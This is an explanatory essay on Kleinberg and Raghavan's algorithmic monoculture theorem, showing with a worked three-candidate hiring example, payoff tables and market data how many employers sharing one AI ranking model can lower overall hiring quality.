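# Kleinberg and Raghavan's algorithmic monoculture result applied to many deployers of one AI model

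## What algorithmic monoculture is and how many deployers come to use one AI model

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that make the same errors. Hiring is the usual example. If a hundred employers use one program to rank applicants and each interviews those at the top, all hundred rely on the same assessment of each applicant. Under polyculture, the opposite arrangement, each decision-maker uses its own algorithm or evaluator, so an applicant whom one employer underrates may do well with another. The same contrast arises in lending, medicine and criminal justice, where software is also replacing individual judgement.

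The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan introduced the technical use of "algorithmic monoculture" in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), where it means that many decision-makers use the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, broadened the term to include systems that are only built similarly, such as two programs trained on the same data or built on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other companies adapt to their own tasks). The broader definition fits the present AI market better, but it leaves open whether similarly built systems make similar mistakes. In the 2022 paper's experiments, sharing training data reliably led to similar mistakes, while sharing a foundation model did so only sometimes.

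A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI model built by someone else to make or support its decisions. The shared model is the one model or algorithm available to every deployer. A firm that does not use the shared model relies instead on a private evaluator, its own way of ranking candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan call this a "human evaluator", but it could also be a program the firm wrote for itself, provided nobody else uses it.

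Two evaluators have correlated errors when they misjudge the same cases more often than they would by chance. Suppose that two recruiters each misjudge 10 applicants in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will misjudge the same person about once in 100 applicants (10% of 10%). If both copy their verdicts from one program with the same error rate, both will misjudge the same 10 applicants in 100, although neither recruiter has become less accurate. Human recruiters can have correlated errors too, for instance because they hold the same prejudices.

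### The agricultural analogy

The term "monoculture" comes from farming. A region that plants a single crop gets that crop's advantages, but one pathogen can destroy the whole harvest, whereas a region with several crops will probably keep some of them. Computer security researchers adopted the comparison because machines that run identical software share its flaws, so an attack that works on one works on all. Kleinberg and Raghavan also quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who applied it to credit and wrote that lenders' methods of assessing borrowers had converged and then failed together when the economy declined.

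In all these versions of the worry, the shared crop or program performs well in ordinary years, until a shock makes it fail for everyone at once. Someone who accepts this picture may reasonably decide that monoculture's good average results are worth a small risk of disaster.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that average decisions can get worse even without a shock. Two firms competing for the same candidates can each have good reason to adopt a shared ranking that is more accurate than their own, yet together hire worse people than if both had kept their private evaluators. They define social welfare narrowly, as the total value of the candidates hired. An applicant whom every employer rejects because of one program's mistake has a separate complaint, which this definition does not cover.

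The farming analogy is a poor guide to that result because it leaves out competition. In a year without disease, a wheat field yields no less because the neighbour planted the same variety, but an employer can do worse in a normal year because a rival uses the same ranking. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) also warn against relying on the analogy, which they call obvious but do not treat as decisive. After reviewing the objections to monoculture, they conclude that it is less of a problem than its critics have supposed.

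### Dominant strategies and Braess's paradox

Two ideas from game theory explain how sensible choices can produce a bad result. A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a firm whatever the other firms do. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no firm can gain by changing only its own choice. If every firm has a strictly dominant strategy, the only equilibrium is for every firm to play it. The outcome is then easy to predict, but it may still be bad.

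The best-known illustration is Braess's paradox, named after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, in which a new road can make every journey longer. In a simple example, 1,000 drivers travel each morning from a suburb to a city, through either a northern or a southern town. The northern route is a narrow road followed by a motorway, and the southern route is a motorway followed by a narrow road. A motorway takes 25 minutes however many cars are on it. A narrow road takes one minute for every 50 cars, so it takes 10 minutes with 500 cars and 20 minutes with all 1,000. The drivers split evenly between the towns, so everyone's journey takes 10 + 25 = 35 minutes.

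Now the authorities open a link from the northern town to the southern one that takes almost no time to cross. A driver can take the narrow road north, cross over, and take the other narrow road into the city. The first driver to try this gets there in about 20 minutes. A narrow road never takes more than 20 minutes and the motorway always takes 25, so the new route is the dominant strategy however many drivers use it. All 1,000 drivers take it, both narrow roads fill up, and the journey takes 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, five more than before the link opened. No driver can save time by switching back alone, because either old route would take 20 minutes on a full narrow road and 25 on the motorway.

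Kleinberg and Raghavan describe their result as a Braess's paradox for screening algorithms, with the shared algorithm in place of the new road that slows traffic. In both cases, each party's best choice for itself can leave everyone worse off. The firms lose because they choose from the same people using the same ranking, including its mistakes, and not because the software slows down when more firms use it.

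### How many organisations use AI

Estimates of AI use by U.S. businesses differ by a factor of about three. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, while 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in some business function around the turn of the year. Weighting firms by number of employees raises that figure to 32%, because large firms use AI more. The weighted figure is probably the better guide for hiring, since large employers handle so many of the applications. Comparisons with earlier years need care because in November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business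 function, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026).

Payment records give a much higher number. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that 56.8% of the businesses whose spending passes through the finance company Ramp paid for AI in October 2026. The gap is partly due to the different dates and partly due to the samples, since Ramp has records only for its own customers and the Census survey is nationally representative. Even so, Ramp's index leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, as the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis notes in *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

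That omission matters for hiring, where an employer with no AI contract may still receive a ranked list from its recruiting software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 report that over 90% of US employers used algorithms to screen or rank applicants. The report predates the spread of large language models, so most of those algorithms must have been simpler. But it suggests that employers who adopt an AI model for screening often use it to replace or supplement older software, and that they had already stopped having a recruiter read every résumé.

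### How few suppliers they buy from

Developers can choose from hundreds of AI models, but use is concentrated among a few makers. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) that by December 2025 OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to AI models, had listed 651 models from 85 makers. Only 10 of those makers sold closed models, which customers cannot download and run themselves, and that number had not changed since April. Yet closed models handled about three quarters of the traffic. Over the year, the largest maker's share of all use ranged from 25% to 50%, and the second largest's from 15% to 30%.

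Concentration is much greater within each kind of task than across the marketplace as a whole. Economists measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000, two equal firms 5,000 and four equal firms 2,500. Programming, health and marketing each scored between 3,000 and 5,000. Translation scored close to 8,000, about the same as a market split 89% to 11% between two suppliers. The category scores are more relevant here than the overall score because deployers who compete with one another tend to do the same kind of work.

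Demirer and colleagues also studied individual firms, using records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of these firms used only one model in a given month. The share using several had doubled in two years, but one model still accounted for more than 90% of usage at most of those firms. They seem to have been trying out other models rather than regularly seeking second opinions. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so the figures provide little evidence of how firms choose between makers.

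On OpenRouter, a leading model usually kept first place for only a few months, and none of the ten most used models in December 2025 had existed in February. By December, those ten accounted for about 60% of all use. So deployers switch models often, and many of them switch to the same ones at about the same time.

The ranking of AI companies also varies. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at large companies and found 78% using OpenAI's models in production and 44% using Anthropic's, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Among Ramp's customers in October 2026, Anthropic led, with 44.8% of businesses paying it, against 40.6% for OpenAI and 6.3% for SpaceXAI. Only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, or about half of all paying businesses. These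 figures don't show whether any of them uses both companies' models to assess the same applicant.

Spending is even more concentrated. According to Kharazian, the top models (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) accounted for 69.5% of October's spending. But 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic, and engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. The spending figures mostly reflect programmers' use, so we can't infer from them how recruiters or loan officers choose a model.

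The evidence for hiring software is patchier, and much of it comes from vendors. HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments, counted over 30% of the Fortune 100 among its clients in 2021. By May 2023 it counted over 60%, along with eight of the ten largest US federal agencies. Jobscan, a résumé-advice company, finds that Workday and SuccessFactors together supply the applicant tracking systems of 52.4% of the Fortune 500 in 2026. Pin, which sells recruiting software, finds less concentration among its own customers, whose more than 600 recruiting teams use 23 tracking systems, none with over a sixth of the total. Both findings can be right if the largest employers tend to use the same few systems while other employers use a wider range.

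An applicant tracking system stores applications and need not rank applicants, so sharing one is weak evidence that employers share a ranking. The volumes are still large. *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (Law and the Workplace, 2025) reports that Workday, in a lawsuit over age bias, told the court that 1.1 billion applications were rejected using its tools in the relevant period. Workday also argued that a tool's effect could vary between employers because it may train itself on each client's own workforce. The court did not accept this as a reason to separate the applicants' claims. It remains a serious point about monoculture, because one supplier can deliver different rankings to different employers. The same point applies to the 156 employers that Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied, all clients of one screening vendor.

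### Why a deployer picks the shared model

Employers can come to use the same model without coordinating. An employer that ignores its rivals will want the most accurate ranking it can get, because a more accurate ranking puts a better candidate first on average. Cost also favours a shared model, because few organisations have the data, computing power and expertise to train a leading one, and a maker with thousands of customers can spread the expense over all of them. The employer will probably test the model on its own past cases, but even a sound test cannot show how the model's value will change once a competitor buys it too.

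Developers move quickly to better models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor on OpenRouter fell almost one for one as use of the new model rose. But price keeps many buyers from choosing the best model. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7 on the capability index that Demirer and colleagues used, while nine tenths of the traffic went to models scoring about 0.6 or less. For many tasks, then, deployers pick the most accurate model for the money. The theorem still applies to them, because it requires only that the shared ranking be somewhat more accurate than the firm's own. A cheap model adopted by thousands of employers could therefore do as much damage as an expensive one.

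Kleinberg and Raghavan consider two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, with a single vendor giving both the same ranking. An employer in 2026 is in a much more complicated situation. It picks from several models, gives its chosen model its own instructions, and competes with some of the model's other users but not most. Its recruiters' judgements may also never have been very independent. It is therefore unclear whether the theorem applies to this employer or only to the two firms in the proof.

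## The two-firm hiring model and why adopting the better algorithm can lower welfare

The theorem concerns two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each candidate has a true value, which is what an employer would gain by hiring them and is the same for both firms. Kleinberg and Raghavan write the values of n candidates as x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ, from best to worst. The firms know the overall distribution of values to expect but not which candidate has which value, so each has to rely on a ranking that may contain mistakes.

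Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own private evaluator or the shared algorithm. Private evaluators make mistakes independently of each other and of the algorithm, whereas two firms that both use the algorithm get the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and candidates accept any offer they receive. The first firm hires the top candidate on its ranking, and the second hires the highest candidate on its own ranking who is still available.

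Each firm picks its source before it knows whether it will hire first or second, so it has to consider both positions. The firm that hires first gets its top choice whatever ranking its rival has. The rival's ranking matters only to the firm that hires second, because its top choice may already be taken. Any harm from adopting the algorithm must therefore fall on the firm that hires second.

### Accuracy, utility and welfare

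Kleinberg and Raghavan treat a ranking as a random draw from all possible orders of the candidates. A number θ (theta) measures accuracy, and draws tend to be better when θ is higher. Both private evaluators have accuracy θ_H (H for "human"), and the algorithm has accuracy θ_A.

The proof makes three assumptions about accuracy, θ. First, a small change in θ changes the probability of any particular order only slightly. Second, the probability of the correct order approaches 1 as θ grows without limit. Third, a higher θ gives a better top choice on average from the full pool, and one at least as good on average after some candidates have left. The third assumption covers reduced pools because the firm that hires second chooses from one.

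A firm's utility is the expected value of the person it hires. For a firm that hires first, this is U_A if it uses the algorithm and U_H if it uses its private evaluator. For a firm that hires second, Kleinberg and Raghavan use two letters, with the rival's choice first and the firm's own choice after it. So U_AH is what a firm with a private evaluator expects when it hires after a rival that used the algorithm. Social welfare W is the sum of the two firms' utilities:

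W_AA = U_A + U_AA when both use the algorithm

W_HH = U_H + U_HH when both use private evaluators

Each firm has an even chance of hiring first, so when both make the same choice, each expects half of W. If W_AA is below W_HH, each firm expects to do worse when both adopt the algorithm than when both keep their private evaluations.

### The two conditions

The result does not hold for every pattern of error. Kleinberg and Raghavan require two conditions, which they call a preference for the first position and a preference for weaker competition.

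For the preference for the first position, take two independent rankings, π and σ, with the same accuracy. Let π₁ be the value of the candidate whom π puts first, π₂ the value of the candidate whom it puts second, and so on. The condition is that, for every θ above zero,

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

Here E means the average over all the random draws, and the vertical bar means "given that". In words, when two independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second.

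A ranking's first choice is normally better than its second, but the condition covers only cases where an equally good evaluator preferred somebody else. At most one of the two evaluators can be right, so their disagreement is a reason to doubt the first choice. The condition holds if, despite that doubt, the first choice is still expected to be better than the second.

Kleinberg and Raghavan illustrate the condition with a committee that has two posts to fill. The committee ranks the candidates and hires the top one. For the second post, it can hire the runner-up from the same ranking, or it can meet again the next day, rank everyone again and hire the highest-ranked candidate who remains. If the condition holds and the new ranking is independent of the old one, the committee should meet again, even though its members know no more on the second day.

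The preference for weaker competition compares two possible rivals. Let π and τ be independent rankings with the lower accuracy θ₂, and σ a ranking with the higher accuracy θ₁. Write top(π without c) for the value of the candidate whom π places highest once candidate c has gone. The condition is that, whenever θ₁ is greater than θ₂,

E[top(π without σ₁)] < E[top(π without τ₁)]

A firm that hires second does better if its rival used the less accurate ranking, because that rival more often leaves a good candidate behind. In terms of the firms' utilities, U_AH is lower than U_HH whenever the algorithm is more accurate than the private evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan construct patterns of error that break each condition, although this one also sounds inevitable.

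### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 applies when the candidates' values and the evaluators' errors satisfy both conditions. In that case, for any private accuracy θ_H there is a higher algorithm accuracy θ_A at which adopting the algorithm is each firm's strictly dominant strategy, yet welfare is lower than if neither firm adopted it.

The theorem guarantees that, however good or bad the private evaluators are, adopting at least one better algorithm lowers welfare, but not that adopting every better algorithm does.

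The proof begins with a firm whose rival uses a private ranking. The rival's pick is independent of both rankings the firm could use, so the firm does better with the more accurate one. Whenever θ_A is greater than θ_H, that is the algorithm, which gives the firm a better choice when it hires first and at least as good a choice when it hires second.

The harder case is a firm whose rival has already adopted the algorithm. Suppose for now that the algorithm is exactly as accurate as a private evaluator. If the firm hires first, it does equally well with either. If it hires second, its rival has already taken σ₁, the algorithm's top candidate. The firm must then take σ₂ if it also uses the algorithm. If it uses a private ranking π instead, it takes π₁, or π₂ if the rival has hired π₁.

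Compare the two options. When π and σ agree on the top candidate, the private firm gets π₂ and the adopter gets σ₂, which have the same average value because the rankings are equally accurate. When they disagree, the private firm gets its first choice, π₁, while the adopter still gets σ₂. By symmetry, σ₂ is worth the same on average in those cases as π₂. The whole difference between the options is therefore

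U_AH − U_AA = Pr(π₁ ≠ σ₁) × E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁]

where Pr means probability. The preference for the first position makes the right-hand side positive. At equal accuracy, then, a firm whose rival has adopted should keep its private evaluator. An independent ranking is worth something to it because it often gets a first choice, where an adopter would have to settle for the algorithm's second.

A firm whose rival has adopted the algorithm compares U_A + U_AA for adopting with U_H + U_AH for staying private. (Each sum is twice the firm's expected utility, since it hires first half the time.) Staying private is better when the algorithm is only as accurate as private evaluation, but adopting is better when the algorithm is nearly perfect, because two adopters then almost always hire the two best candidates. Both sums change smoothly as the algorithm's accuracy rises, so the firm is indifferent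 at some accuracy in between.

At that indifference point,

W_AA = U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH < U_H + U_HH = W_HH

The equality in the middle holds because, at this point, a firm whose rival has adopted the algorithm does equally well by adopting it or staying private. The inequality holds because a private firm does worse against an adopter, which is a stronger competitor, than against another private firm. So when both firms adopt, each is worse off than before the algorithm existed.

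At the indifference point, adopting the algorithm is only weakly dominant, because a firm whose competitor adopts it does equally well either way. Kleinberg and Raghavan complete the proof by making the algorithm slightly more accurate. A small enough improvement makes adoption strictly better for each firm without closing the gap between W_AA and W_HH.

### A worked example with three candidates

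Let the candidates be Ana, worth 2, Ben, worth 1, and Cora, worth 0. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which an order becomes less likely with each pair of candidates that it gets the wrong way round. If d is the number of such pairs, the probability of an order is

Pr[π] = φ^(−d) / Z

where φ (phi) is the accuracy and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At φ = 1 all six orders are equally likely, and every wrong pair makes an order φ times less likely. Kleinberg and Raghavan set θ = φ − 1 to fit this model into the theorem, but it is simpler to keep φ. The private evaluators have accuracy 2 and the algorithm has accuracy 2.2.

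| Order | Pairs the wrong way round | Probability at accuracy 2 | Probability at accuracy 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cora | 0 | 38.1% | 41.4% |
| Ana, Cora, Ben | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Ben, Ana, Cora | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Ben, Cora, Ana | 2 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Cora, Ana, Ben | 2 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Cora, Ben, Ana | 3 | 4.8% | 3.9% |

A private evaluator ranks Ana first with probability 4/7 (57.1%), Ben with probability 2/7 and Cora with probability 1/7. A private firm that hires first therefore has an expected value of U_H = 2 × 4/7 + 1 × 2/7 = 1.4286. The algorithm ranks Ana first 60.2% of the time, Ben 27.4% and Cora 12.4%, which gives U_A = 1.4776.

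What a private firm expects when it hires second depends on who has gone:

- If Ana has gone, it prefers Ben to Cora two times in three and expects 0.6667.
- If Ben has gone, it prefers Ana to Cora 16 times in 21 and expects 1.5238.
- If Cora has gone, it prefers Ana to Ben two times in three and expects 1.6667.

When the firm hires after a rival that uses private evaluation, those three outcomes have weights 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so U_HH = 1.0544. When the rival uses the algorithm, the weights are 0.602, 0.274 and 0.124, so U_AH = 1.0256. The value is lower because the stronger rival takes Ana more often, which is an example of the preference for weaker competition.

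If both firms adopt the algorithm, the one that hires second gets whoever is second on the shared ranking. In this example, that person is worth exactly 1 on average (U_AA = 1), however accurate the algorithm is, because Ana and Cora are equally likely to be ranked second by mistake and their values average to Ben's. All the benefit of the algorithm's accuracy therefore goes to the firm that hires first.

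In the last case, an adopter hires after a private rival, and the same calculation with the algorithm's probabilities gives U_HA = 1.0854. Averaging each firm's utility over the two hiring positions gives the payoffs below.

| | Rival stays private | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays private | 1.2415 | 1.2271 |
| Firm adopts | 1.2815 | 1.2388 |

Each number is the expected value of the firm's own hire. In both columns, adopting is better. It raises the expected value from 1.2415 to 1.2815 if the rival stays private, and from 1.2271 to 1.2388 if the rival adopts. Both firms therefore adopt and expect 1.2388 each, which is less than the 1.2415 each would have expected if neither had been able to adopt.

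The loss is only about 0.2%. The first hire's value rises from 1.4286 to 1.4776, but the second hire's falls by more, from 1.0544 to 1. Neither firm hires Ana in 11.6% of cases with two private evaluators and in 12.4% with the shared algorithm, even though the algorithm ranks her more accurately. If the shared ranking puts her last, neither firm hires her, whereas with private evaluators one firm may still hire her when the other ranks her last. The firms hire the ideal pair, Ana and Ben, slightly more often with the algorithm (60.2% of cases against 59.9%), but this does not make up for missing Ana more often.

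No personnel department would detect a change of that size from its own records. Kleinberg and Raghavan argue more generally that the damage from monoculture may persist at a low level and be hard to notice unless a sudden shock draws attention to it.

### Why the best outcome is for one firm to adopt

Hedden and Raghavan relate the result to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both stayed silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of four payoffs, T > R > P > S. A player gets T by confessing alone, R if both stay silent, P if both confess, and S by staying silent alone. The example fits this definition with "adopt" in place of "confess", since 1.2815 > 1.2415 > 1.2388 > 1.2271.

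Full cooperation is usually assumed to be best in the familiar version of this game, but here the two firms do better on average if one adopts the algorithm and the other stays private than if both cooperate by refusing it. They average (1.2815 + 1.2271)/2 = 1.2543 when only one adopts, compared with 1.2415 when both refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a game "pure" only if no mixture of choices would serve both players better than full cooperation, so this one is impure. Even if each firm tossed its own coin to decide whether to adopt, each would expect 1.2472, which is still more than if both refused.

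The welfare loss in the example therefore comes from the second adoption. When one firm adopts the algorithm, it gains 0.0400 and its rival loses 0.0144, so their combined welfare rises. When the rival also adopts, it gains 0.0117 but the first firm loses 0.0427, so their combined welfare falls. The rival still adopts because it gains and the loss falls on the first firm.

In this case, banning the algorithm would improve only slightly on universal adoption, and it would lose the larger gain from letting one firm use it. But that split is unfair as well as unstable. The firm that doesn't adopt expects 1.2271, less than if neither firm had adopted, so it has good reason to complain even though the two firms' combined payoff is highest under the split.

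### How accurate the algorithm must be to do harm

The algorithm in the example is only slightly better than the private evaluators, and the harm depends on that. Keep the private accuracy at 2 and let the algorithm's accuracy φ vary. A firm that hires first with the algorithm expects

U_A = (2φ² + φ) / (φ² + φ + 1)

and U_AA stays at 1, so welfare when both adopt is U_A + 1. This rises steadily with φ. Two accuracies then mark the range in which both firms adopt to their joint cost.

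Universal adoption is the firms' dominant choice and also gives lower welfare than no adoption only when the algorithm's accuracy φ is between about 2.14 and 2.22. The lower limit is the indifference point from the proof, where U_A + 1 = U_H + U_AH. For these values the equation reduces to 19φ² − 20φ − 44 = 0, whose positive solution is about 2.137. Below this, a firm whose rival has adopted prefers to evaluate candidates privately. At the upper limit, universal adoption and universal private evaluation give equal welfare, so U_A + 1 = W_HH = 2.4830. This reduces to 76φ² − 71φ − 218 = 0, whose positive solution is about 2.224.

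In percentage terms, a private evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does harm if its rate is between 59.3% and 60.5%. The harmful range is also narrow for other private accuracies. If the private evaluators have accuracy 4, it runs from about 4.36 to 4.68.

The loss is greatest at the bottom of the range, where it reaches about 0.8% of W_HH. Suppose one firm has adopted the algorithm, the other has stayed private, and the vendor then improves the algorithm from just below 2.137 to just above it. The improvement is just enough to make the private firm switch, which lowers the two firms' combined welfare from about 2.50 to 2.46. Further improvements raise welfare again.

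Below the range, when the algorithm's accuracy is between 2 and 2.137, Kleinberg and Raghavan find two kinds of equilibrium. In one, a single firm adopts the algorithm, and welfare is higher than if neither had. In the other, each firm adopts with some probability, and both are worse off than if both evaluated privately. At an accuracy of 2.1, for instance, each firm would adopt about 75% of the time and have an expected payoff of 1.2359. Both lose because firms do better against weaker competition. A firm that randomises must expect the same payoff from adopting as from staying private, and staying private is now worse because the other firm may adopt. In this example, harm is certain between 2.14 and 2.22, but a failure to coordinate can also cause it at lower accuracies.

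When the algorithm's accuracy is above 2.224, both firms adopt it and do better than they would without it. A split, with only one firm adopting, would still be better than universal adoption up to an accuracy of about 2.518, at which the algorithm puts the best candidate first 64.3% of the time. Above that, universal adoption is the best of the three arrangements. With a perfect algorithm, the firms would always hire Ana and Ben, for a total of 3, compared with 2.48 with private evaluators.

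A much better algorithm therefore raises welfare, and the theorem gives no reason to keep it from anyone. Hedden and Raghavan describe the gap in performance as modest and as arising only under particular conditions, which seems right for the two-firm model. If AI models improve quickly while private evaluators do not, a model might pass through the harmful range in a single release. The theorem is more worrying where the shared model stays only slightly better than firms' own evaluations, perhaps because the outcome is hard for anyone to predict, as future job performance may well be.

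### What the model assumes

Besides the two conditions on errors, the argument rests on several assumptions that a deployer of an AI model may not meet.

The most important assumption is probably that the private evaluators are independent. Hedden and Raghavan call this implausible, whether the evaluators are people or programs. If the evaluators already make the same mistakes, firms lose less independence by adopting the shared algorithm. In the extreme case where both private evaluators in the example always produced the same ranking, each firm would expect 1.2143 by staying private, and the shared algorithm, at 1.2388, would be a clear improvement.

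The opposite assumption applies to the algorithm, which gives every firm that uses it the same ranking. If the algorithm kept its accuracy of 2.2 but drew an independent ranking for each firm, both firms could adopt it and each expect 1.2669, which is better than any outcome in the payoff table except that of a lone adopter. The welfare loss therefore comes entirely from the firms sharing one ranking. How much of that loss remains with an AI model depends on whether two deployers with different instructions and different data about the candidates get the same answer.

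The theorem also covers only two firms, one post at each and a single algorithm. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg (not Jon), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) extend the model to any number of firms and any number of private or shared sources, but keep the assumption that a candidate is worth the same to every firm. Real employers want different things, and two of them can use one ranking without much conflict if each wants a different kind of person and the model takes this into account. In both versions, candidates have no preferences among employers.

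The original model also assumes that each firm hires the remaining candidate highest on its ranking, even if it suspects that the ranking is wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues examine a version in which each firm may choose freely when its turn comes, and find that under mild assumptions it has no need to choose differently. This assumption is therefore fairly harmless as long as firms hire one after another and can see who is left.

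Sharing an algorithm does more harm when firms choose whom to interview at the same time. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) model this case in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, with firms that all see the same scores. If every firm interviews the highest scorers, they compete for the same few people, and most of their offers are turned down. A firm that anticipates this may do better by interviewing, say, the top tenth and the third tenth of applicants and skipping the second tenth, where it expects too much competition. This problem differs from the one in Theorem 1, because Kleinberg and Raghavan's firms always fill their posts and lose only in the quality of the people they hire, whereas Baek and colleagues count the number of successful hires. An employer whose rivals use the same AI model could face both problems.

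The model also assumes that each firm uses either the algorithm or its private evaluator, but in practice a recruiter may read the algorithm's list and then move some names up or down. It further assumes that firms know how accurate both sources are, though few employers know this about their own recruiters.

Finally, the model assigns no cost to either source, so firms adopt the algorithm only to get better hires. Real deployers often adopt AI to save labour, and these savings can cause harmful adoption at accuracies where the original model has none. At an algorithm accuracy of 2.1, universal adoption gives each firm an expected hire quality of 1.2270, but a firm facing an adopter would get 1.2340 by using its private source. If adopting also saves each firm the equivalent of 0.01 in hire quality, both adopt. Each then gets 1.2370 including the saving, which is less than the 1.2415 it got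 when both used private sources. A saving above about 0.0145 would outweigh the loss in quality and leave the firms better off, although their hires would still be worse.

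## Which patterns of ranking error satisfy the theorem's two conditions

Two evaluators can rank the best candidate first equally often and still make very different mistakes further down the list. Those mistakes matter because a firm that hires second from a shared ranking gets the candidate ranked second. Kleinberg and Raghavan checked their two conditions, the preference for the first position and the preference for weaker competition, against the standard mathematical models of noisy rankings and found that whether the conditions hold depends on the kind of noise.

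### The Mallows model

In the Mallows model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking φ times less likely. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such rankings satisfy both conditions for any number of candidates with any values.

Ana, Ben and Cora are again worth 2, 1 and 0, and two independent rankings have accuracy 2. A ranking is twice as likely to start with Ana and then Ben as with Ben and then Ana. But the preference for the first position covers only cases where the two rankings have different people on top. The other ranking has a different top choice 3/7 of the time when Ana is first and 5/7 of the time when Ben is first. In the cases that count, the odds on the right order are therefore only 6 to 5 (2 × 3/5), rather than 2 to 1. The same calculation gives 5 to 3 for Ben and Cora, and even odds for Ana and Cora. A ranking's first choice is therefore still better than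 its second in these cases, by about 0.095 on average. In larger pools too, the odds are even only for the best and worst candidates, and the right order is more likely for every other pair.

The preference for weaker competition holds for a different reason. A rival's choice affects a private firm that hires second only if both firms want the same person. With a private rival, this happens in 42.9% of cases, and the firm then loses 0.87 on average by moving to its next choice. With a rival that uses the algorithm of accuracy 2.2, it happens in 44.0% of cases, and the average loss is 0.92 because the person both firms want is more often Ana. The proof shows that under the Mallows model, a more accurate rival always increases both the chance that the firms want the same person and the average loss when they do.

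The Mallows model ignores how much the candidates differ in value. If Ana were worth 2,000 instead of 2, the six possible orders would keep the same probabilities, although any real evaluator would find her much easier to spot. Kleinberg and Raghavan therefore recommend caution about the result.

### Gaussian and Laplacian noise

A random utility model adds random noise to each candidate's true value and ranks the candidates by the sums, so it is less likely to reverse two candidates whose values are far apart. The noise may be Gaussian (the bell curve) or Laplacian, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that with three candidates, both kinds of noise satisfy both conditions, whatever the candidates' true values.

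Suppose the rival has hired the top scorer on the shared ranking. Everyone left must have scored lower on that ranking than the person hired. An independent ranking of the people left has no such limit, so its top score tends to be higher. The independent ranking is therefore the better guide if a higher score is stronger evidence that a candidate is good.

Whether it is stronger evidence depends on the noise. The table gives the odds that the higher scorer is the better candidate when two candidates' true values differ by one standard deviation of the noise. The third row is for Gumbel noise, a skewed distribution that leads to the Plackett-Luce model below.

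| Noise | Higher score equals the weaker candidate's true value | Higher score equals the stronger candidate's true value | Higher score is two standard deviations above that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.9 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 12.4 to 1 |
| Laplacian | 1 to 1 | 7.2 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 |
| Gumbel | 3.6 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 |

With Gaussian noise the odds keep improving as the score rises. Kleinberg and Raghavan left open whether their Gaussian result extends beyond three candidates, but for the preference for the first position it does. Let f be the density of the noise, F its cumulative distribution and r = f/F. If the highest remaining score is s, the odds that it belongs to candidate i and not to candidate j are

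r(s − xᵢ) / r(s − xⱼ)

For standard Gaussian noise, the second derivative of log r is minus the variance of a normal variable truncated from above, so it is negative. The odds therefore rise with s whenever i is the better candidate, and a ceiling on the scores always lowers the expected value of the top-scoring candidate left, however many candidates there are. This argument doesn't cover the preference for weaker competition, which Kleinberg and Raghavan proved only for three candidates.

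With Laplacian noise, the odds that a candidate is strong rise with their score and then fall, because a very high score is more likely to be luck. In a small pool, the highest remaining score is often low enough that a higher one would be better evidence of strength. In a large pool, somebody nearly always has a lucky draw, so the top scores tend to lie where the odds are falling. This probably explains the result of a simulation in which Kleinberg and Raghavan gave 15 candidates uniformly distributed values. The firm hiring second did better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an independent one of equal accuracy.

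### The Plackett-Luce model

With Gumbel noise the odds are the same at every score, so independence has no benefit. The resulting rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, which fills a list from the top. At each step it picks one of the remaining candidates with probability proportional to exp(θx), where x is the candidate's value and θ the accuracy. After a candidate is removed, each remaining candidate is therefore as likely to come next in the original ranking as to come first in a new, independent ranking.

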